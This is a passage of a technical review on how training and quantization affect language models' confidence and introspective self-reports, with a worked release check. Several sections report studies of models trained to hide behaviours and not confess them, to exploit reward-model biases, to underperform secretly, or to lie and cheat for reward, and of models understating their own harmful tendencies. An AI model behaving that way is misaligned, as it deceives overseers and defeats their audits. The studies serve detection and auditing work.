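Token confidence fell much more than in Khan and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model. Some of the drop may come from the change in the text before the answer, since a bare "Beignets" has no "Answer:" in front of it. Each AUROC is also imprecise because there were only about ten errors per condition.

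A 7-billion-parameter version at 4 bits did better than the small model at 16 bits, with 93.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.98 for token confidence, but its stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.69. A larger quantized model may therefore be the better choice when memory is limited, if token confidence can be used. There seems to be little or no comparable work on how quantization affects stated confidence in text-only models.

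### Comparing subjects with AUROC and M-ratio

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, found that quantization can change which subjects a model's confidence is least reliable in, depending on how reliability is measured.

The measure that changed was the M-ratio, one of the measures from psychology that try to allow for task performance:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

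Here d′ measures how well the model performs the task. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer's confidence would separate right from wrong answers as well as the model's does. An M-ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence is as informative as its performance allows, and a lower value means that it is less informative than that.

Cacioli asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits per weight and at roughly 5. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

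| Subject | AUROC, 16 → 5 bits | d′, 16 → 5 bits | Meta-d′, 16 → 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 → 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 → 0.710 | 0.559 → 0.891 | 0.862 → 0.540 | 1.542 → 0.606 |
| History | 0.672 → 0.669 | 0.722 → 0.675 | 0.339 → 0.415 | 0.470 → 0.615 |
| Geography | 0.668 → 0.629 | 0.648 → 0.410 | 0.518 → 0.497 | 0.798 → 1.210 |
| Science | 0.643 → 0.619 | 0.461 → 0.365 | 0.663 → 0.493 | 1.436 → 1.352 |

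The four subjects rank in the same order at both precisions by AUROC, but arts goes from first to last by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio rankings, but the published values give −0.2. With four subjects, either figure means only that the rankings don't match.

Cacioli attributes the reshuffling to d′, the denominator of the M-ratio, which changed by different amounts in different subjects. This accounts for most of the reshuffling. If d′ had stayed at its 16-bit values, only arts and science would have swapped places, and the rank correlation would have been 0.8. But it accounts for only half of the fall in the M-ratio for arts, where d′ rose by a factor of 1.6 and meta-d′ fell by the same factor.

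AUROC was also less stable than the unchanged ranking of subjects suggests. Its values moved by up to 0.04, and the top three subjects were only 0.012 apart at 16 bits. The experiment covers one model and four subjects, and M-ratios are unstable when d′ is below about 0.5, as it was for science at both precisions. It is doubtful that d′ measures difficulty here, because at 16 bits it was lower for science than for arts, even though the model got 70% of science questions right and 65% of arts questions.

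Cacioli discovered all this after failing to improve the model's confidence in science, its weakest subject. Science had the lowest M-ratio, 0.788, in an earlier 5-bit test on other questions, so Cacioli trained a low-rank adapter on 651 science examples meant to raise the model's confidence when it was right. The gap in average log-probability between right and wrong science answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ did not improve, because two groups of scores can overlap just as much even when their averages move apart.

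Cacioli attributes this failure to the change in precision, from 5 bits for the diagnosis to 16 bits for the final test. That can't be the whole explanation, because the diagnosis also failed on new questions at 5 bits, where science again had the highest M-ratio of the four subjects. The M-ratio was probably too noisy to use for choosing a training subject.

### Quantizing a model after other training

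Teams usually quantize a model last, after fine-tuning and preference tuning, so its effects could combine with theirs. None of the studies above measured confidence at two precisions both before and after the same training step. Cacioli came closest, but tested the adapted models only at 16 bits because the software couldn't convert them to the 5-bit format.

Fine-tuning and quantization may interact, because fine-tuning often changes each weight by much less than a rounding step. If the step is 0.1 and training adds 0.01 to every weight, about nine in ten rounded weights stay the same and the rest move by a full 0.1. Rounding preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise. An adapter that improved a model's calibration at 16 bits could therefore lose some of its benefit at 4 bits, even if quantization does little harm to the original model.

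## Reports on the model's own behaviour and internal states

A team that has just fine-tuned a model might ask it whether it now gives in more often when a user pushes back, or whether it has picked up a habit that nobody intended. The answers are introspective reports, and training could affect the model's abilities to predict what it would do, to describe behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, and to notice a change in its own activations.

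A model can report correctly on itself just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of an outside predictor given the same information. If the model is more accurate, they say it has privileged access to facts about itself.

### Predicting a single reply

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own replies. For example, they showed a model a prompt asking for the next animal in a list and asked what the second letter of its reply would be. They then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction. If the model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a perfect prediction gives "a" a probability of 70%.

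Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common result would. After 30,000 training examples, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new datasets, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage in self-prediction.

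The training also improved calibration, which here means how closely the predicted probabilities matched the frequencies of the model's own replies, whether or not those replies were right. On the animal lists, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Learning to predict the other model reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely reply, so the model can't have learned the other probabilities from them. Llama's gains were smaller on properties other than the animal lists.

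The models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a user could sway them. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its reply internally and then reads off a feature such as its second letter, which would be possible for a one-word reply but not for a page of text.

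Newer work disagrees about whether models have privileged access to themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access and that it arises without explicit training. Model size may explain some of the disagreement.

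### Predicting a tendency

For most purposes, a team needs to know how often a model does something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of such rates in nine evaluations, which covered demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating to earn a reward, among other things. Six of their 12 models were small or mid-sized. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

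Each evaluation was divided into conditions, and the model predicted a rate for each one. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. In the pushback test, each condition was an MMLU subject, and the measured rate was how often the model abandoned a right answer in that subject. A model that predicts 0% for every condition, as Llama-3.3-70B did in this test, scores zero.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
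|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The last column may overstate how well other models' answers predict a model's behaviour, because averaging several answers removes noise. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, so they contained almost nothing specific to the model that gave them. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which can be obtained without asking any model about itself, correlated at 0.53 with the model's behaviour.

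Models can only have specific knowledge of their own behaviour if they behave differently from one another. They barely differed on the test of general knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. In the two tests of whether agents follow policies, the share was as high as 97%. Asking about the model itself worked better in these two tests than asking about agents in general (+0.11 against −0.09, and +0.22 against +0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21), so even these results aren't good evidence of self-knowledge.

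Asking models about themselves added a bias. For harmful behaviours, they gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', though the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

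### Training on a record that goes out of date

Training a model on measurements of its own behaviour, the obvious way to correct its self-reports, also changes that behaviour. For example, if a model agrees with 30% of a set of statements, and training it to report "30%" makes it agree with 45%, the report is accurate only for the model before training.

Blandfort and Pawar describe this as a fixed-point problem. Training the original model M₀ on the record of some model M produces a new model:

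G(M) = M₀ fine-tuned on the measured behaviour of M

The record is accurate only if G(M) behaves like M. A team could measure G(M₀), train M₀ again on the new record, and repeat until the behaviour stops changing. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this on four models, measuring each model's tendency to agree. The table compares the models' predictions with their behaviour before and after training.

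| Model | Average change in behaviour | Correlation before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

They write that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, still partly describes its old behaviour. By these correlations, that is truer of Qwen, whose predictions match its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions match its new behaviour better. But correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the rates, so Llama's predicted rates could still be too close to its old ones.

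A model's self-predictions can also improve because its behaviour becomes more like that of other models. On the demographic bias test, training raised the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, which doesn't reflect self-knowledge. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29, the largest of the four models. The gains didn't carry over consistently to other evaluations.

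Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*. Llama's accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its next reply, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. A rate across hundreds of situations would not be represented in any single run. They suggest testing this hypothesis with a probe.

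### Self-ratings after harmful training

Models may more easily report a large change in their general character. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

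| | Original models | After harmful training | After corrective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: self-rating | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code: measured harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: self-rating | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between self-rating and harmfulness was 0.79. After the corrective training, the trivia models' self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour did, rather than lagging behind it. Most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller models. The self-rating and harmfulness scales aren't strictly comparable, since the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten responses.

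These ratings needn't involve self-knowledge. A model that has learned to answer like a villain may well call itself evil just because that is another villainous answer. Vaugrante and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with an outside model's predictions, so their study can't show whether the ratings come from self-knowledge or from this learned way of answering.

### Introspection adapters

Training can also target these reports directly. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started from one model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each to have a known behaviour such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single low-rank adapter, shared by all the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour:

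loss = −average of log p(description of behaviour i | question, M + Δᵢ + A)

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the fixed change that gave copy i its behaviour, and A is the adapter. The questions could apply to any copy, so the adapter has to use the effects of Δᵢ to identify the right description. A second stage used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. On a model with 52 known habits of exploiting a reward model's biases, the adapter revealed 16 of the habits, compared with 2 revealed without it, but never revealed the aim behind them, which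 was to score well with the reward model.

False reports are a serious problem. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that secretly underperform on tests, 33.0% of its responses described something like this behaviour, compared with 15.8% on models that don't underperform. If one model in a hundred secretly underperforms, a single such report raises the probability from 1% to only about 2%. When they applied the adapter to the original model, it reported many behaviours that the model didn't have and that came from the adapter's training examples.

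In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that the adapter mostly draws out information the model already has.

The behaviours in these experiments were trained in deliberately, but teams usually worry about the unintended side effects of fine-tuning. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. They measured whether each had become safer, riskier or neither in 13 categories of harmful request, and trained adapters to report the result. Their own design, DAIA, processes the original model's activations separately from the change caused by fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracy of these three-way reports on models that were not used to train the adapters.

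| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
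| DAIA | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking a fine-tuned model directly was worse than guessing at random among the three labels. DAIA was the best method in all four columns, but with new categories on Gemma it barely beat always giving the same answer. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were used for testing. On models from the training set, with new categories, the probe did about as well as DAIA. The adapters' clearer advantage is that they can describe a change in words, and DAIA's descriptions were consistently better than the ordinary adapter's.

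### Noticing an injected concept

Concept injection is the technique behind the tests in which Claude models sometimes noticed an injected thought. To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. This gives a vector v, which the experimenter adds to the activations h in one layer:

new h = h + α × v

where α sets the strength. In control trials, the experimenter asks whether the model detects a thought but adds nothing. A model that always says yes detects every injection but has no ability to tell them apart from controls, so the useful measure is the detection rate minus the rate of false alarms.

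Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 control trials, where no thought was injected, with Anthropic's released Claude models. The base models showed no net ability to detect injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same contrast in open models. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in 42% of control trials and about 40% of trials with an injection. The instruction-tuned version gave no false alarms and detected 11% of injections at a strength of 2.

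The researchers then used the public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B to look for the training step responsible. They also briefly trained copies of the supervised model on 5,000 preference pairs.

| Model | Detection minus false alarms | Detected and named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Released model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Released model after DPO | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| Supervised model + DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
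| Supervised model + DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Supervised model + DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Supervised model + more supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |

Imitating the preferred answers alone didn't help (last row), which is strong evidence that the contrast between better and worse answers matters. A different loss that also contrasts answers worked about as well as DPO (+14.3). The subject of the pairs mattered much less. Training on any one type of data gave a positive score, from +3.8 to +14.9, so the model didn't need examples about introspection.

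The ability is still very limited, since the released DPO model detected and named only 3.5% of the concepts. Much of the improvement came from false alarms falling to about zero. In Gemma, the researchers traced detection to late-layer features that produce a default "no". An injection activates earlier features that suppress these late-layer features, so the answer can become "yes". They didn't find this circuit in the base model.

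Preference tuning therefore creates this ability, even though it can harm calibration, as the results for Tülu 3 and Zephyr showed. The two effects might be related, because if a model leans slightly towards "no" without an injection, sharpening its probabilities would remove the false alarms. But sharpening alone can't easily explain the detections, because the supervised model said "yes" less often with an injection than without one. The calibration results come from other models, but researchers could use the public OLMo checkpoints to measure both effects on the same model.

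### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

A model can answer "no" when asked about an injected concept, even when the injection is detectable in its activations. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. They wrote the first reply in advance so that the model couldn't infer the concept from its own words. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

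They also used the logit lens, a technique that converts the activations in earlier layers into token probabilities. The effect of an injection appeared around layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" could approach 100%. The last two or three layers then suppressed most of the effect.

Changing the prompt brought some of the signal into the answer. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this question. In Llama-3.3-70B, though, the document lowered accuracy, averaged over injected and control trials, from 75.2% to 37.9%.

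Some of the effect may come from general uncertainty. Injections hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. In several conditions, this shift was larger than the one for the question about injection. Asking the model which of nine concepts had been injected gives better evidence. With the best prompt, the late layers contained 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the answer, which random disturbance wouldn't produce.

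### Does this count as introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. Like Lindsey's definition, theirs requires the model to represent its own state, as a program might inspect its memory rather than just use it. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. The report would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but nobody would say the rule monitors itself.

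The self-prediction results in *Looking Inward* are good evidence of privileged access for short replies. They don't show that the model meets the stronger condition, because it could work out its reply internally without representing that it is doing so.

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the prompt contains no trace of the concept. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. This suggests that they detect something unusual but can't tell where it came from. Consistent with this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that Qwen did about equally well when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to its weights.

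Lindsey found some evidence to the contrary. When a concept was injected into Claude models as they read an unrelated sentence, the models could report the concept and still copy the sentence correctly at rates well above chance, so they were evidently not just mistaking the injection for text. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their own test on those models, which aren't open, so the strongest models might pass it.

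Training a model for these tasks may not settle the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trains small models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. A model that learns this must use information from its activations, but Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may simply build a mechanism for the task. The same doubt applies to introspection adapters, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim theirs produce introspection in the strict sense.

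Some of a model's reports do seem to depend on its internal state, but there is little evidence of self-monitoring in the strong sense. This matters if a team asks a model whether someone has tampered with its activations, because a model that can detect only that something is unusual would also report tampering when the prompt is strange.

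## Testing again after each training step

A team can't predict how a training step will change its model's confidence, so it has to test again after each one. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compared 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure before and after supervised fine-tuning. Confidence became worse at ranking answers in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The paper concludes that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the original model.

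### Choosing the questions before training

The team should choose its test questions before training starts, so that it can keep them out of the training data and can't pick them to suit the result. Questions that the base model nearly always gets right reveal forgetting. Rare questions, such as those about obscure products, show whether the model still has low confidence when it is guessing. The team should separately score unanswerable questions, such as those about a feature that doesn't exist, because every confident answer to them is an error.

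The set also needs questions from outside the training domain. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on maths problems to state its confidence more accurately. On maths tests, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.142 and AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799. On general questions, ECE also fell, from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC dropped from 0.657 to 0.612. Testing only on maths would have missed that the model became worse at ranking its answers to general questions by confidence.

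A team should use some questions to choose prompts and fit corrections, and keep the rest for the final test. Blandfort and Pawar chose their settings on one set of test conditions, then scored a second, frozen set once. If a team keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the test questions have in effect become training data.

### Running the same test on every version

For each version, the team should generate the answers once, save them, and compute every confidence readout from the saved answers. Müller and colleagues did this so that a difference between two readouts couldn't come from different random samples.

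It's risky to pick one way to measure confidence at the start and drop the others. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the best measure for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on translation changed between early and late epochs. The best moment to measure confidence can change too. In Li and colleagues' comparison, on-policy distillation gave the best confidence signal before the reasoning, but the model trained on teacher text had the best one during it.

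For multiple-choice questions, the file should contain the probability of every option. Xie and colleagues compared the raw probability of the chosen label with its share of the total probability of all valid labels. For Gemma-3-4B on yes-or-no questions, the AUROC was 0.457 for the raw probability and 0.788 for the share. If a training step makes a model more likely to start with "The" than with "Yes", the raw probability of "Yes" falls even though the model still favours "Yes" over "No" just as strongly. The file should also record replies with no usable confidence, because dropping them can make a version look better than it is.

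The team also has to check again which questions the model can answer. Suppose it labelled 1,000 questions as known or unknown by sampling the base model's answers, and fine-tuning then taught the model 120 of the unknown answers and made it forget 80 of the known ones. Under the old labels, high confidence on the 120 looks like overconfidence and low confidence on the 80 looks like underconfidence, although both are appropriate. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem within a single training run, where a success rate measured on an earlier version of the model soon went out of date. They kept updating the rate by sampling new answers from the current model.

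Each version should be tested both with and without the chat template, since the template accounted for half or more of the rise in high-confidence errors in the control described under preference tuning. Testing with the template shows what customers will get, while using the same plain prompt for every version gives a cleaner comparison of the weights. Müller and colleagues instead chose the prompt for each model that put the most probability on the answer letters. This is fairer to models that handle a format poorly, but the prompt may then differ between versions.

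The last test should use the exact model that will be deployed, with its adapters merged, its weights quantized and its usual sampling settings. A good result for the 16-bit model with a separate adapter may not hold for the deployed model, because merging can remove the averaging that a Bayesian adapter relies on, and rounding errors can be larger than the small changes from fine-tuning.

### What each score can hide

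Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.79 and gets 89% of them right, and gives another 500 a confidence of 0.81 and gets 71% right. Ten bins of equal width separate the two groups at 0.8, so ECE is 0.10. Four bins of equal width put both groups in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so ECE is 0.

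SmoothECE, which Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2023, avoids fixed boundaries. It replaces each answer with a small bell curve centred on its confidence:

SmoothECE = ∫ |(1/N) × Σ K(t, cᵢ) × (yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt

Here cᵢ is an answer's confidence, yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and K(t, cᵢ) is the height of its curve at confidence t. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel only when their confidences are close. The method sets the width of the curves equal to the resulting score, so the team doesn't have to choose it. In the example, SmoothECE is about 0.03. SmoothECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, so the team should also report average confidence minus accuracy.

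ECE can also fall just because accuracy rose, as it did after self-distillation. It can be close to zero when every answer has the same confidence, as with the daily 30% rain forecast. Müller and colleagues therefore publish each ECE with a plot of accuracy against confidence and the number of answers in each bin.

AUROC would expose that collapse, but it ignores the level of confidence and gives half credit for ties. Strict pairwise ranking (SPR), which Zhang and colleagues used in their self-distillation tests, gives ties no credit:

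SPR = P(c_right > c_wrong) = AUROC − ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

In outcome B of the thousand-question example, SPR would fall from 0.54 to 0, while AUROC would fall only to 0.5. But SPR also penalizes harmless ties. A model that states confidence in steps of 10% will have more ties than one that uses single percentage points, so it is best to report both AUROC and SPR.

A good AUROC may also come from something simpler than self-knowledge. Longer answers are often less accurate, so any score that falls with length can look informative. Lin and colleagues checked for this in their survey of agents by comparing an agent's stated chance of success with a predictor that saw only the current step number. The agent's estimate had an AUROC of 0.591, hardly better than the step predictor's 0.562.

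Their experiment also shows that overall calibration error can be low even when the estimates at one step are far off. The agent answered 300 questions by searching for information and estimated its chance of success at each step. On average, its estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 28 points too high at the fourth. Correcting the estimates reduced the overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.125 to 0.028, but the fourth-step estimates were still 26 points too high. Only 55 of the 300 runs reached the fourth step, so the error there had little effect on the overall ECE.

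For the same reason, a team should report separate scores for each kind of question, along with the number of high-confidence errors and their share of all high-confidence answers. The number and the share can rise at very different rates, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B. The Brier score is a useful single measure for choosing between versions, but if it worsens, the team still needs the other measures to find out why.

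### How many questions are enough

If a model makes no errors in 300 trials, its true error rate could still be almost 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, zero errors in n trials rules out rates above roughly 3/n at the usual 95% level. For high-confidence errors, n is the number of high-confidence answers, so if the model gives a confidence of at least 0.95 on a quarter of its answers, the team needs about 1,200 questions to get 300 such answers.

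Testing two versions on the same questions measures the change between them much more precisely. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 70% to 68%, because 60 answers go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right. The 95% margin of error for the change is ±2.0 points. If each version had answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the margin would be ±4.1 points, and reaching the same precision would require more than four times as many questions.

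A paired bootstrap gives an interval for a change in ECE:

1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and take both versions' answers to each one.
2. Compute each version's ECE and subtract.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If both versions are overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, and the team can estimate the margin of error for the change in ECE in advance. It is about 1.96 × s / √N, where N is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the change in confidence minus correctness on a single question. If 12% of answers change between right and wrong and confidence typically moves by 0.2, s is about 0.4. This gives a margin of ±0.045 with 300 questions, ±0.025 with 1,000 and ±0.014 with 3,000. With 300 questions, the team could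 not distinguish a rise of 0.03 from noise.

ECE is also biased upwards in small samples, because random gaps between confidence and accuracy within each bin add to it in whichever direction they fall. With ten bins of equal size and about 70% accuracy in each, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.07 on 300 questions, 0.04 on 1,000 and 0.02 on 3,000. A team can estimate this figure for its own test by keeping the model's confidences, marking each answer right at random with a probability equal to its confidence, and computing ECE. Lin and colleagues use a simulated calibrated model in a similar way.

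For each bootstrap resample, the team has to refit everything it fitted to the original data. Lin and colleagues got an interval of 0.018 to 0.076 for their corrected estimates when they only resampled the results, and 0.017 to 0.133 when they also refitted the correction each time. They resampled whole runs because the steps of one run share an outcome. For the same reason, a team with several answers per question should resample whole questions. The bootstrap doesn't measure variation between training runs, so the team has to repeat the training to measure that.

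### Testing introspective reports

Introspective reports need their own controls. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, most of the positive correlations between self-reports and behaviour failed at least one control.

Two of these controls are to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and to ask other models about themselves. If either set of answers predicts the tested model's behaviour as well as that model's own answers do, asking it about itself has added nothing. After fine-tuning, the base model is an especially useful comparison. If its answers predict the tuned model's behaviour as well as the tuned model's own answers do, there is no sign that the tuned model can report what training changed.

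The comparison must give the same information to the model predicting its own behaviour and to the separate model predicting it. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models a record of the models' past behaviour, the correlation between the models' self-predictions and their behaviour was 0.19. A separate model that saw the same record reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the record.

The team also has to measure the behaviour again after every training step, including any step meant to improve the reports, since the earlier measurements apply only to the earlier model. It needs enough trials per situation, because a rate of 50% measured in ten trials has a standard error of 16 points. If the true rates also vary by about 16 points between situations, even a perfect predictor of the true rates would reach a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar estimate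 this ceiling for each test and exclude tests whose measurements are too noisy.

### An invented release check

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model on support conversations, applies DPO and quantizes the result to 4 bits. Its system will send out answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 and pass the rest to a person. Before training, the team chooses 2,000 answerable questions and sets four limits. Accuracy must not fall below the base model's, ECE must not exceed 0.05, AUROC must not fall more than 0.03 below the base model's, and the 95% interval for the error rate among high-confidence answers must stay below 5%. The team tests every version with the prompt that customers will use.

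| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SPR | Errors at ≥ 0.95 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 69.0% | 0.014 | 0.792 | 0.691 | 8 of 400 (2.0%) | Baseline |
| After fine-tuning | 72.0% | 0.030 | 0.789 | 0.681 | 14 of 560 (2.5%) | Pass |
| After DPO | 73.0% | 0.169 | 0.790 | 0.684 | 202 of 1,380 (14.6%) | Fail |
| After DPO, rescaled | 73.0% | 0.014 | 0.790 | 0.684 | 18 of 620 (2.9%) | Pass |
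| Rescaled, 4 bits | 71.0% | 0.038 | 0.729 | 0.611 | 48 of 600 (8.0%) | Fail |
| Rescaled, 8 bits | 72.9% | 0.013 | 0.789 | 0.682 | 19 of 616 (3.1%) | Pass |

The DPO model is the most accurate in the table, but it would send out 202 wrong answers. Its AUROC and SPR are almost unchanged, so it still ranks its answers about as well as before. The team therefore keeps the model and fits Platt scaling on 1,000 separate questions, which gives a = 0.6 and b = −0.7. This lowers the confidence of 760 answers from 0.96 to 0.77. The system now sends out 620 answers instead of 1,380 and passes.

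The 4-bit version would pass a test of accuracy and ECE alone. It fails because the ranking is worse, and 8% of the answers it would send out are wrong. Refitting the scaling wouldn't help, because it would lower the confidence of the top 600 answers from 0.97 to about 0.92, their actual accuracy, and the system would then send out nothing.

The team decides to release the 8-bit version, which needs about twice the memory. The team tests this version on 300 unanswerable questions, and it answers none of them with a confidence of at least 0.95. It could still answer up to 1% of such questions confidently, which the team accepts. Because the team used the 2,000 questions to choose between two versions, it confirms the choice on new questions before release.

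### Checks without an answer key

A company usually has far more customer questions than known answers. It can still run the base and tuned models on those questions and compare their outputs.

The most informative comparison uses the questions to which both models give the same answer, because their accuracy on these is identical. If the base model's average confidence is 75% and the tuned model's is 90%, at least one of those averages must differ from the accuracy by 7.5 points or more. If earlier tests showed that the base model was well calibrated on similar questions, the tuned model's confidence is more likely to be wrong. This isn't certain, because agreement between the models can be a sign that an answer is right.

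The team can also check how much the system's behavior changes when they change its confidence threshold. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. If intermediate confidences suddenly disappear after a training step, the team has good reason to run the full test, and they can notice this without labels.

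These comparisons miss any mistake that both models make with the same confidence. They also can't show whether a changed answer is an improvement. If the tuned model has learned about a new product, it should disagree with the base model and be more confident, and a model that has learned something false about the product would look the same. Label-free checks are therefore best for monitoring between full tests and for choosing which answers a person should mark. (Some methods go further and use the base model's confidence to correct the tuned model's.)

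### Does anyone require such a test?

As of late 2026, no law or technical standard seems to require developers to measure calibration after each training step, or even once before release. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are and which metrics they used to measure this, but it doesn't name calibration as one of the metrics.

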